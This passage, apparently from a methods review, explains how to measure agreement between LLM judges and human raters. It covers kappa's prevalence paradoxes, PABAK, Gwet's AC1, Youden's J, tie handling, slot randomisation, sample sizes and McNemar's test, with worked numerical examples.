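Zhang and colleagues, who assembled LLMEval2, report that their panel of judges reached "a remarkable 93% agreement level among humans". This does not mean that the panel and people agreed on 93% of items, and the figure does not come from LLMEval2. It comes from a separate test in Chinese, in which a panel of GPT-4 copies chose the best of three responses. The panel matched 74% of the human labels, while agreement among people was 80%:

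> 0.74 / 0.80 = 0.925, or about 93%

The result is a ratio of two agreement rates and is easy to misread. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the same calculation would give GPT-4 "105% agreement" (0.85 / 0.81). A judge that chose one of the three Chinese responses at random would get 42%, because the ratio does not correct for chance. Kappa describes the panel's performance better. It was 0.60 for the panel and 0.46 for a single GPT-4.

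Zhang and colleagues also estimate that people need to check only 23% of the panel's verdicts to raise its accuracy from 74% to 80%. Checking 23% of items at random would correct about 23% of the mistakes, raising accuracy by about six percentage points. But this assumes the checkers never make mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with people agreeing 80% of the time.

### Can a judge stand in for a person?

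Even a fair human baseline does not settle how close to it a judge must be. Three recent methods offer different rules.

Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before they respond. Three people and each judge compared every answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass, a judge's scores first had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges met this condition. The second test compared the judge's average kappa with the three people to the average kappa among those people, which was 0.801:

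> z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa among people) / standard deviation of the kappas among people

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They classed 23 of the 54 judges as human-like and 4 as super-consistent, so half passed. They acknowledge that a super-consistent judge may be more reliable than people, or may oversimplify difficult cases.

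This method compares individuals with individuals, so it avoids FairEval's mistake. Its weakness is the standard deviation, which comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of people. If the kappas between people were 0.795, 0.800 and 0.805, a judge with a kappa of 0.79 would have a z of −2.4 and fail. If they were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with 0.73 would have a z of −0.9 and pass. A judge therefore passes more easily when some annotators are less reliable than others.

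The published z-scores also do not fit the stated baseline. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, below the baseline of 0.801, but its z-score is positive (+0.41). The scores change sign at a kappa of about 0.78, which suggests that Han and colleagues used a lower baseline to calculate them. This makes the count of 27 less certain. The judges also had a reference answer, so a kappa near 0.8 here does not mean they would do as well on open-ended comparisons.

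Calderon and colleagues turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Researchers repeat these steps for each annotator:

1. Leave the annotator out and use the others' votes as the reference.
2. On each item, calculate the share of those votes that the judge matches and the share that the left-out annotator matches.
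3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε.

The judge passes if it wins this test against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests. The margin allows the judge to be slightly worse than a human annotator because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

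Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge is closer to the other annotators on 20, the left-out annotator is closer on 25, and the two tie on 55. The judge does at least as well on 75% of items and the annotator on 80%, a difference of 0.05. The judge wins with a margin of 0.2 (p-value about 0.01) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p-value about 0.23). Because the margin can decide the outcome, researchers should choose it before they see the results.

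Calderon and colleagues tested six models, and none passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on 77% of items, but did not win against any of the three experts. This is less favourable than Zheng and colleagues' result for the older GPT-4, partly because Calderon's test fails a judge unless the data show that it is good enough. The data were limited, since each item had about two votes on average and leaving out one annotator often left a single vote as the reference. The result therefore does not prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

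The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large projects. Omar and colleagues therefore developed a version that does not depend on who cast each vote. It draws a random sample of items and three human votes on each, replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this 300 times with new samples. The judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04. The judge passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

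Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Letting each judge use its best prompt raised this to 95, or 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. One image dataset also had independently known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the right judges passed. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

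The test becomes meaningless if people hardly agree. When alpha among people is 0, their votes agree no more than random ones would, so replacing one with a random verdict doesn't lower agreement. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out using it for the image and speech preferences mentioned above.

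### When an item has no single right label

All these methods treat agreement with other people as the goal. But some items have more than one defensible label, which Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy. A rater who has to choose between a lively response and a practical one may consider both choices equally reasonable.

When annotators can choose only one label, a majority vote can mark a verdict as wrong even if they all find it acceptable. Suppose seven of ten people choose A but would also accept B, while the other three choose B and would not accept A. The majority label is A, so a judge that answers B gets no credit, although all ten people accept B and only seven accept A. If annotators could mark every label they found acceptable, researchers could score the judge by the share of people who accept its verdict, and B would get 100%.

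Annotators can disagree even when an item has a correct answer, for example because some of them missed an error in a proof. Omar and colleagues also argue that most uses of human labels, such as training or evaluating a model, need a single target per item. For those uses, they consider it reasonable to look for what annotators have in common and treat the remaining variation as noise.

That approach is harder to defend when the variation follows group lines. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators, with different right answers to the same items for each group. A judge that followed the large group usually passed their test, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated. The alternative annotator test also tends to favor the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as win, tie and lose, a judge gets the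 best possible score by giving the majority label on every item, however narrow the majority.

Omar and colleagues suggest two remedies for studies in which the differences matter. One is a stricter test that also fails a judge if it makes the votes much more uniform than people's own votes. The other is to run the test separately within each group, which requires at least three votes per item from every group. A benchmark with two groups would therefore need six votes per item, twice as many as FairEval has.

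## When does kappa mislead, and what are the alternatives?

Kappa can be close to zero even when two raters agree on more than nine items in ten, if almost all items have the same label. Such imbalance is common in safety tests but rare in pairwise comparisons where the order of the responses is randomized. Both kappa and raw agreement also depend heavily on how researchers count ties. Several other statistics avoid some of these problems, but each has its own weaknesses.

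### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose a person and a judge each label the same 100 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Almost all the responses are safe.

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Human: B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters match on 92 items, so raw agreement is 0.92. But both use A for 94% of items, which makes chance agreement very high:

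> p_e = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887
>
> κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

If the raters had instead agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe responses, raw agreement would still be 0.92, but chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.84. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) credits this paradox to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described it in 1990.

The cause is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

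> κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

The fraction divides the actual number of mismatches by the number that chance would produce. Both cases have eight mismatches. Chance would produce 50 with balanced labels but only about 11 with the skewed ones, so the fraction is 16% in the balanced case and 71% in the skewed case.

Mild label imbalance lowers kappa only slightly. According to *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, two raters with 90% raw agreement have a kappa of 0.80 if they agree on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and 0.76 if the ratio is 2.6 to 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the paradox becomes noticeable when about 60% of items have the same label, but the large drops in kappa occur only when the imbalance is much greater.

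Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, uses a simple model to show how kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label items A or B, each is correct 95% of the time whichever label is right, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of items however common each label is, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the items are truly A, 0.49 if 94% are, and 0.14 if 99% are. The raters are equally accurate in all three cases, so it seems unfair for their score to depend on how common each label is.

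Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when the two raters use the labels in different proportions, even though raw agreement is the same. If all eight mismatches in the table were items that the person labelled A and the judge labelled B, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.31. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this is a general property of the formula.

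### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, removes the effect of skewed labels by evening out the table. Shankar and Bangdiwala attribute it to Byrt and colleagues. It replaces the two kinds of match with their average, so 90 and 2 become 46 and 46. It does the same for the two kinds of mismatch, which are already equal here. Kappa on the new table is 0.84. With two labels, the result depends only on raw agreement:

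> PABAK = 2p_o − 1 = 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84

Gwet gives the same formula under an older name, the G-index, and extends it to q labels by setting chance agreement to 1/q. The extension has the weakness described earlier, because adding a third label that nobody uses would raise PABAK from 0.84 to 0.88.

PABAK is easy to interpret, but it only rescales raw agreement, so it ranks any set of judges on the same items exactly as raw agreement does.

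Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet argues that two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and that raters guess on only some items. With two labels, a guess matches the other rater's label about half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of items on which at least one rater guesses.

That share is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters use the labels. Raters who guessed on every item would use each label about half the time, while skewed labels suggest that they mostly knew the answer. If π is the average of the two raters' shares for A, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are balanced and 0 when there is only one label. In the example, π is 0.94:

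> share of items with a guess = 4 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.226
>
> p_e = 0.226 / 2 = 0.113
>
> AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

Chance agreement is 0.113 in AC1 and 0.887 in kappa. With two labels, these values always add up to 1 if the raters have the same label shares, so skew has opposite effects on the two measures. The next table keeps eight mismatches, four in each direction, and changes only how common A is.

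| Share of items each rater labels A | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 94% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 96% | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, the raters never agree on a B. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, and that Landis and Koch's labels for kappa do not apply to AC1. An AC1 of 0.91 therefore does not count as "almost perfect" on their scale.

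### Why the low value is defensible

The person and the judge each called six responses unsafe, but they agreed on only two. This is a poor result for anyone who wants a judge that finds unsafe responses, and 0.29 is a better summary of it than 0.91.

A judge that labels every response safe would match the person on 94 items, two more than the judge in the table.

| Judge | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa |
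|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds two of the six unsafe responses | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Labels everything safe | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

PABAK and AC1 are both higher for the judge that never looks at the responses. Gwet interprets a rater's skewed labels as a sign of certainty, but that reasoning fails here because a rater may also use one label out of habit.

This also happens with human raters. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.858 for avoidant personality disorder. Two raters would get these values if they assessed eight patients and one rater diagnosed the disorder in one patient and the other in none. The pair agreed on most patients, but there is no evidence that they could recognise the disorder in the same person.

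A low kappa also doesn't prove that a judge is bad at recognising the rare label, because so few B items give little evidence either way. If the raters had agreed on B for two of the eight disputed items, kappa would be 0.54 instead of 0.29. If they had disagreed on the two items that both raters labelled B, kappa would be −0.05. Changing the labels on four items can therefore move kappa from below zero to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

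An even smaller difference had a larger effect in a recent test of safety judges. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models evaluate 300 responses to questions on subjects such as financial advice. Each judge saw every response in English and in five translations and, among other tasks, judged whether it was a refusal. Almost none of the responses were refusals.

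| Judge | Agreement with itself across languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 |

Command-A's figures would fit a judge that labelled one response a refusal in only one language. Gemini's would fit a judge that labelled one response a refusal in all six languages and another in only one. If so, a single response in 300 accounts for the difference between alphas of 0.00 and 0.86. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that high raw agreement in such cases reflects how common a label is rather than reliable judging. But they also report raw agreement alongside alpha, because skewed labels can make alpha low or unstable even when verdicts rarely differ.

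A better response than replacing kappa with another single number is to report agreement on each label separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990. For each label, the calculation divides twice the number of matches by the number of times the two raters used it in total:

> agreement on A = 2 × 90 / (94 + 94) = 0.96
>
> agreement on B = 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33

These two numbers show that the raters agree about safe responses but not about unsafe ones. Neither number is corrected for chance, but a reader who also has the four counts can calculate any of the other measures.

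Researchers can also collect more items with the rare label to get more evidence about it, but the new set then no longer resembles the data the judge will work on. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that choosing items non-randomly can considerably bias an estimate of agreement. Researchers who report kappa from such a set should also report the proportion of each label in that set and in the normal data.

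### A study that left kappa out

Sometimes the labels are skewed on purpose. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether judges prefer responses that look well sourced. Part of the test required pairs in which one response had citations or similar features but was otherwise no better than the other. Two people checked 200 such pairs and both called 183 of them equivalent. Zhao and colleagues report a raw agreement of 92.0%, a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. They left out kappa because it drops sharply when one label dominates.

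Kappa on these 200 pairs would have been between about 0.07 and 0.10, assuming the annotators chose between two labels, as the PABAK value implies. That would have looked alarming, even though the annotators had confirmed what the researchers hoped to find. Kappa measures whether annotators agree on which pairs are equivalent and which are not. That can't be measured on a set with hardly any unequal pairs, so it was reasonable to leave kappa out. But PABAK and AC1 add almost nothing to the statement that both annotators called 183 of the 200 pairs equivalent.

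Kappa would have been useful for another part of the study. Zhao and colleagues also built 100 pairs with a moderate difference in quality and 100 with a very slight one. Both annotators preferred the intended response in 91 of the moderate pairs, but in only one of the slight ones. Because the two labels are close to balanced across all 200 pairs, the raw agreement of 98% would give a kappa of about 0.96, the same as the PABAK they report.

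### Random slots balance the labels

In pairwise comparisons, researchers can prevent skewed labels by choosing the slots at random. Suppose people prefer one model's responses on 80% of items and there are no ties. If that model always comes first, 80% of the human labels are A, meaning that the first response is better. If a coin toss decides the order on each item, the stronger model is first half the time:

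> share of A labels = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The expected share of human labels favouring A is 0.5 whatever the model's win rate, although the split in a real sample will be slightly uneven. Chance agreement is then also 0.5 for any judge that always picks a response, even one that strongly favours a slot, because half of its A verdicts and half of its B verdicts would match the human labels by chance. Kappa then equals PABAK, which is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. The prevalence paradox disappears, and kappa ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement.

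Without random slots, kappa can fail completely. If the better response is always in the first slot, every human label is A. Let j_A be the share of items on which the judge answers A:

> p_o = j_A, because the judge is right exactly when it answers A
>
> p_e = 1 × j_A + 0 × (1 − j_A) = j_A, so p_o − p_e = 0 and κ = 0

This holds for every judge, however good, except one that always answers A, for which kappa is undefined.

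RewardBench's standard loader for judges that write out a verdict always puts the better response in the first slot, which produces this result. Norman and colleagues report that kappa is 0.000 for all 21 of their judges with this fixed order, and ranges from 0.616 to 0.898 when the slots are random. Chance agreement rises to equal raw agreement under the fixed order, although they write that it "collapses".

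The zero is at least easy to notice, but the other statistics stay high, and position bias raises them. Suppose a judge picks the better response 95% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second.

| | Random slots | Better response always first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.00 |

AC1 would be about 0.95 under the fixed order. A researcher who looked only at raw agreement, PABAK or AC1 would conclude that the judge was excellent, even though a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. A kappa of exactly zero for several judges is a good reason to check how responses were assigned to slots.

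### How to count ties

Assigning responses to slots A and B at random balances those two labels, but it doesn't affect the number of ties. In the 100-item table used earlier to introduce kappa, the human labels include 10 ties and the judge's labels include 6, with one item labelled a tie in both. The table below gives four ways of counting ties.

| Treatment of ties | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
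|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ties as a third label | 100 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Give half credit when only one rater declares a tie | 100 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Drop items that people called ties | 90 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Drop items that either rater called a tie | 85 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The verdicts are the same in every row. In the last row, 64 of the remaining 85 items match:

> p_o = 64 / 85 = 0.753
>
> κ = (0.753 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.51

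Raw agreement and kappa should therefore be computed on the same items. If a paper reported the 0.75 from the last row beside the 0.39 from the first, readers would probably attribute the whole 0.36 gap to chance. On all 100 items, the correction for chance accounts for 0.26, and the other 0.10 comes from dropping the ties. Norman and colleagues exclude ties from raw agreement on MT-Bench but seem to include them in kappa, which would explain part of the gap they report.

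Dropping ties also hides how badly a judge handles them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends Fleiss' kappa, recommends checking kappa for each label as well as overall. If A and B are merged into a single label, "not a tie", the judge and the people agree on 86 of the 100 items, but chance agreement is 0.852, so kappa is only 0.05. Kappa is 0.42 for A against everything else and 0.46 for B. The judge is therefore fairly good at picking winners but almost no better than chance at recognising ties.

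When ties are dropped, a judge can raise its score by declaring ties on hard items. If it declared a tie on 60 of 100 items and picked the right response on 38 of the other 40, its raw agreement without ties would be 95%. Researchers who drop ties should report how many items they dropped, and how many ties came from the judge and how many from the human labels.

Judges usually declare fewer ties than people. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 conversations from Search Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots that search the web. The visitors called the responses equally good in 20.5% of cases and equally bad in 11.4%, while GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%. The prompt may partly explain this difference, because it recommended a tie when two responses had the same sources and nearly identical information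 but did not mention the case where both were bad.

This difference has a large effect on the scores. Visitors picked a winner in 3,475 conversations. GPT-4.1 chose the same response in 2,298 of them and the opposite one in 1,102, so it agreed with visitors about 68% of the time when both picked a winner. If all conversations are included and both kinds of human tie count as ties, raw agreement falls to about 48% and kappa falls from about 0.35 to about 0.21.

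A prompt can also produce too many ties. When Zhao and colleagues gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations, the share of verdicts favoring a worse response that had citations fell from as much as 50.5% to zero. But the judges also began to declare ties on pairs where people saw a clear difference in quality. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie: correct ones between equivalent responses, reasonable ones on pairs that people find hard to separate, and ties that miss a difference people can see. A table of human and judge labels can at least show how many ties fall on items where people saw a winner, which the total number of ties doesn't show.

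Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts with a two-step method. A model first removed the citation formatting while keeping the substance of the evidence. The judges then compared the cleaned versions and picked the better response in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a validated difference. Since the same judges could tell the responses apart, the problem was mainly the prompt.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

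Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa is the wrong measure when the correct labels are known. Kappa treats the judge and the reference as raters of equal standing, but the researchers see no reason to correct for chance when the reference is known to be right. Their paper covers judges that label one response at a time, for example as violating a safety policy or not. Developers use such judges to estimate how often each of several models breaks the policy.

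For this purpose, they recommend a statistic that William Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests. It combines two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves alone.

> J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so J also equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A judge that flags responses at random gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order but gives random guessing a score of 0.5.

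Collot and colleagues derive J from the way a judge distorts the violation rates it measures. Let x be a model's true violation rate and y the rate that the judge reports. The judge flags a share of the real violations (TPR, the sensitivity) and a share of the acceptable responses (FPR, the false positive rate):

> y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)
>
> y = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x

This is a straight line with slope TPR − FPR, which is J. If the true rates of two models differ by Δx, the judge's estimates differ by J × Δx. A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore halves every difference between models.

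In one of their examples, two judges label the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. The kappa values below are calculated from the counts in that example.

| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
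| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Raw agreement and kappa are higher for the more lenient judge, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on the acceptable responses, which are far more common. J is higher for the stricter judge, which would show more of the true difference between two models. If their true violation rates were 10% and 20%, the measured difference would be 6.1 percentage points with the stricter judge and 4.9 with the more lenient one.

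The slope doesn't account for the random variation that false alarms add, which makes a difference between models harder to detect. When two models have true violation rates of 10% and 20%, the stricter judge reports a 25% larger difference between them, but dividing each judge's difference by its standard error reduces that advantage to about 5%. If the rates are 1% and 5%, the more lenient judge gives a slightly clearer signal. The lenient judge also comes closer to the true rate. For the model with a 10% rate, it would report 12.4% on average, while the stricter judge would report 20.6%. J is therefore a good general guide to choosing a judge for comparing models, but it doesn't always identify the best one when violations are very rare.

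Collot and colleagues tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement. They did not test kappa. They drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. Real candidate judges are usually better and closer to one another in quality, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could differ in practice.

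Using J also means assuming that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. Collot and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if a judge favours models related to it. Suppose two models both break the policy in 10% of responses and the judge catches 80% of violations from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses from the first model and 15% from the second, it will report violation rates of 12.5% and 21.5%. The difference is entirely due to the judge's bias, which a single J calculated on both models' responses together would not reveal.

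They exempt pairwise evaluation from their argument because its labels are "inherently balanced", which makes ordinary accuracy suitable. As RewardBench's loader shows, the labels are balanced only when responses are assigned to slots at random. With balanced labels and no ties, raw agreement equals balanced accuracy, and kappa equals J. The two rates behind balanced accuracy are still worth reporting for pairwise judges, because together they show position bias. In the earlier example, the judge averaged 80%, but it was right 95% of the time when the better response came first and 65% when it came second.

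Pairwise labels are no longer balanced when ties are allowed, but balanced accuracy still gives every label the same weight. On the 100-item table, the judge matches 71% of the human A labels, 71% of the B labels and 10% of the ties, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. One more correct tie would raise the score by 3.3 percentage points, compared with only 0.7 for one more correct A. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that rare labels can make balanced accuracy volatile.

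In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers (2012) warned computational linguists that they cannot meaningfully compare algorithms using accuracy and similar measures unless they control for skew. Youden's J addresses this problem when the reference labels are correct, but many labels in judge benchmarks are human judgments rather than facts.

### When the human label is an opinion

Balanced accuracy and J depend on which rater counts as correct. Suppose two people label 100 items. Both choose A on 90 items and B on 2, and on the other 8 the first person chooses A and the second chooses B. If the first person's labels count as correct, balanced accuracy is 0.96 and J is 0.92. If the second person's do, balanced accuracy is 0.60 and J is 0.20.

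| Reference | Agreement on its A labels | Agreement on its B labels | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Second person | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

If the first person's labels are facts, the second person is an excellent judge who raises a few false alarms. If the second person's labels are facts, the first person misses most of the B items. But if both sets of labels are opinions, there is no reason to choose either row, and kappa's symmetry, which Collot and colleagues criticise, becomes an advantage. Kappa also lets us compare a judge's agreement with people to their agreement with each other, without deciding who is right.

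Errors in the reference labels also take away J's main advantage, its independence from how common each label is. Suppose annotators get 10% of labels wrong, whichever label is correct, and a judge makes no mistakes at all. If half the responses are real violations, the judge's measured J is 0.80. If only 5% are, most of the responses that the annotators call violations are in fact acceptable:

> real violations labelled as violations = 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
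>
> acceptable responses labelled as violations = 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095

The perfect judge flags only the first group, so its measured sensitivity is 0.045 / 0.140 = 0.32. Its measured specificity is 0.99, and J is 0.32. Kappa also falls, from 0.80 to 0.43. When the reference is noisy and one label is rare, neither statistic reliably measures the judge's performance. Improving the labels would help more than switching to a different statistic.

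The choice between J and kappa therefore depends on where the labels come from. *JudgeBench* takes its labels from answer keys and program tests, so it is reasonable to treat them as correct and use J. MT-Bench records preferences on which people often disagree, so kappa is the better choice.

### Which statistic suits which design

For scores on a scale, researchers also have to choose weights for near misses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared how six judges and people at Bloomberg rated the output of legal search systems from 1 to 4. They recommend AC2, a weighted version of AC1, when ratings are skewed, and consider kappa adequate for yes-or-no decisions.

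Their results also show how much the weights matter. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70, and an AC2 of 0.63 with linear weights or 0.78 with quadratic ones. Kappa probably differs from the other statistics largely because they give credit for near misses, not because of skew. The choice of statistic also changed the ranking of the judges. LLaMA2-70B had the lowest raw agreement of the six, at 0.26, but the second-highest rank correlation, at 0.68. It apparently ordered documents well but often gave them the wrong score, so whether it was a good judge depended on whether Bloomberg needed rankings or scores.

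| Design | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|
| Pairwise, random slots, no ties | Raw agreement, separately for each slot; kappa is 2p_o − 1 and ranks judges in the same order |
| Pairwise, with ties | Kappa and raw agreement on the same items, with the number of ties from each side |
| Single responses, labels known to be correct | Balanced accuracy or J, with sensitivity and specificity |
| Single responses, labels that are opinions | Kappa and raw agreement, plus agreement on each label if one is rare |
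| Items chosen so that nearly all have one label | The number of items on which the raters confirmed that label |
| Scores on a scale | Weighted kappa, alpha or AC2, with weights chosen in advance; rank correlation if only the order matters |

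## How many items are needed to tell two judges apart?

Detecting a difference of five percentage points in raw agreement usually takes between a few hundred and about a thousand items, and detecting a difference of one or two points takes thousands. FairEval has 80 items. The number needed depends on how often only one of the judges is right, whether items share questions, and how many people labelled each item.

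### The standard error of kappa

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions people might ask. Another sample would give a different kappa even if the judge stayed the same, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a share such as raw agreement, where n is the number of items:

> SE(p_o) = √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n)

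Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). If chance agreement stays fixed, a change in raw agreement changes kappa by 1 / (1 − p_e) times as much, so the standard error grows by the same factor:

> SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. GPT-4's best score on FairEval without human help was a raw agreement of 0.625 and a kappa of 0.37, which implies a chance agreement of 0.405:

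> SE(κ) = √(0.625 × 0.375 / 80) / 0.595 = 0.091
>
> interval = 0.37 ± 0.18

The true kappa could therefore be from 0.19 to 0.55, or from "slight" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Zhang and colleagues' best method had a kappa of 0.344 on LLMEval2's 2,553 items, with an interval of ±0.03. LLMEval2 has 32 times as many items, and the interval is about six times narrower, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

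The formula assumes that the items are independent, that there are enough of them for a bell curve to describe the variation, and that both the human labels and chance agreement are fixed. Chance agreement is not quite fixed, because it is calculated from label shares that also vary between samples. A longer formula allows for this. On the 100-item table that introduced kappa, it gives a standard error of 0.078, while the short formula gives 0.084. The difference is larger when one label is rare. On the table with 94 safe responses, the longer formula gives 0.18 and the short one gives 0.24.

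### A difference of 1.3 items

Wang and colleagues also tested whether swapping the slots helps more than simply sampling more outputs. Both versions used six outputs per item and cost the same. With three outputs in each order, GPT-4's raw agreement was 62.5%. With all six in one order, it was 60.9%. They concluded that swapping effectively makes judges fairer, but the difference is tiny:

> (0.625 − 0.609) × 80 = 1.3 items

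The gap is not a whole number of items because the 60.9% is an average over 100 random assignments of answers to slots. Averaging reduces the chance variation from slot assignment, but not from the choice of the 80 questions. ChatGPT's gap was 2.5 items in the same direction, which is weak confirmation because the questions and labels were the same. The swap test revealed position bias, but it remains unproven that swapping raises agreement with people more than extra sampling does.

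### Why the comparison should be paired

Suppose judges X and Y are tested on the same 100 items, and a verdict is right if it matches the human label.

| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| X wrong | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

X leads by nine points. If the judges had seen separate samples of 100 items, the standard error of that difference would be:

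> √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) = 0.067

The interval would be 9 ± 13 points, which includes zero. But this calculation allows for the possibility that X got easier items, and here both judges got the same ones. Only the 15 items on which one judge was right and the other wrong can separate them. If d is the share of such items and δ is the difference in raw agreement, the paired standard error is:

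> √((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.15 − 0.09²) / 100) = 0.038

The interval is now 9 ± 7 points, so the same verdicts do support a difference between the judges. Pairing commonly reduces the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared language models that had answered the same questions. Across 40 comparisons, the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for paired samples.

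### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the items on which one judge is right:

1. Count the items on which only X is right (b = 12) and those on which only Y is right (c = 3).
2. Assume that the judges are equally good. Each of the 15 items is then equally likely to favour either judge, like a coin toss.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3. Fifteen tosses have 32,768 possible sequences, of which 576 have at least 12 heads and another 576 have at least 12 tails. The probability, or p-value, is 1,152 / 32,768 = 0.035.
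4. Compare it with a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05. Here the p-value is lower, so the difference counts as significant.

When b + c is large, a formula can replace the counting. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it from 25 such items upwards:

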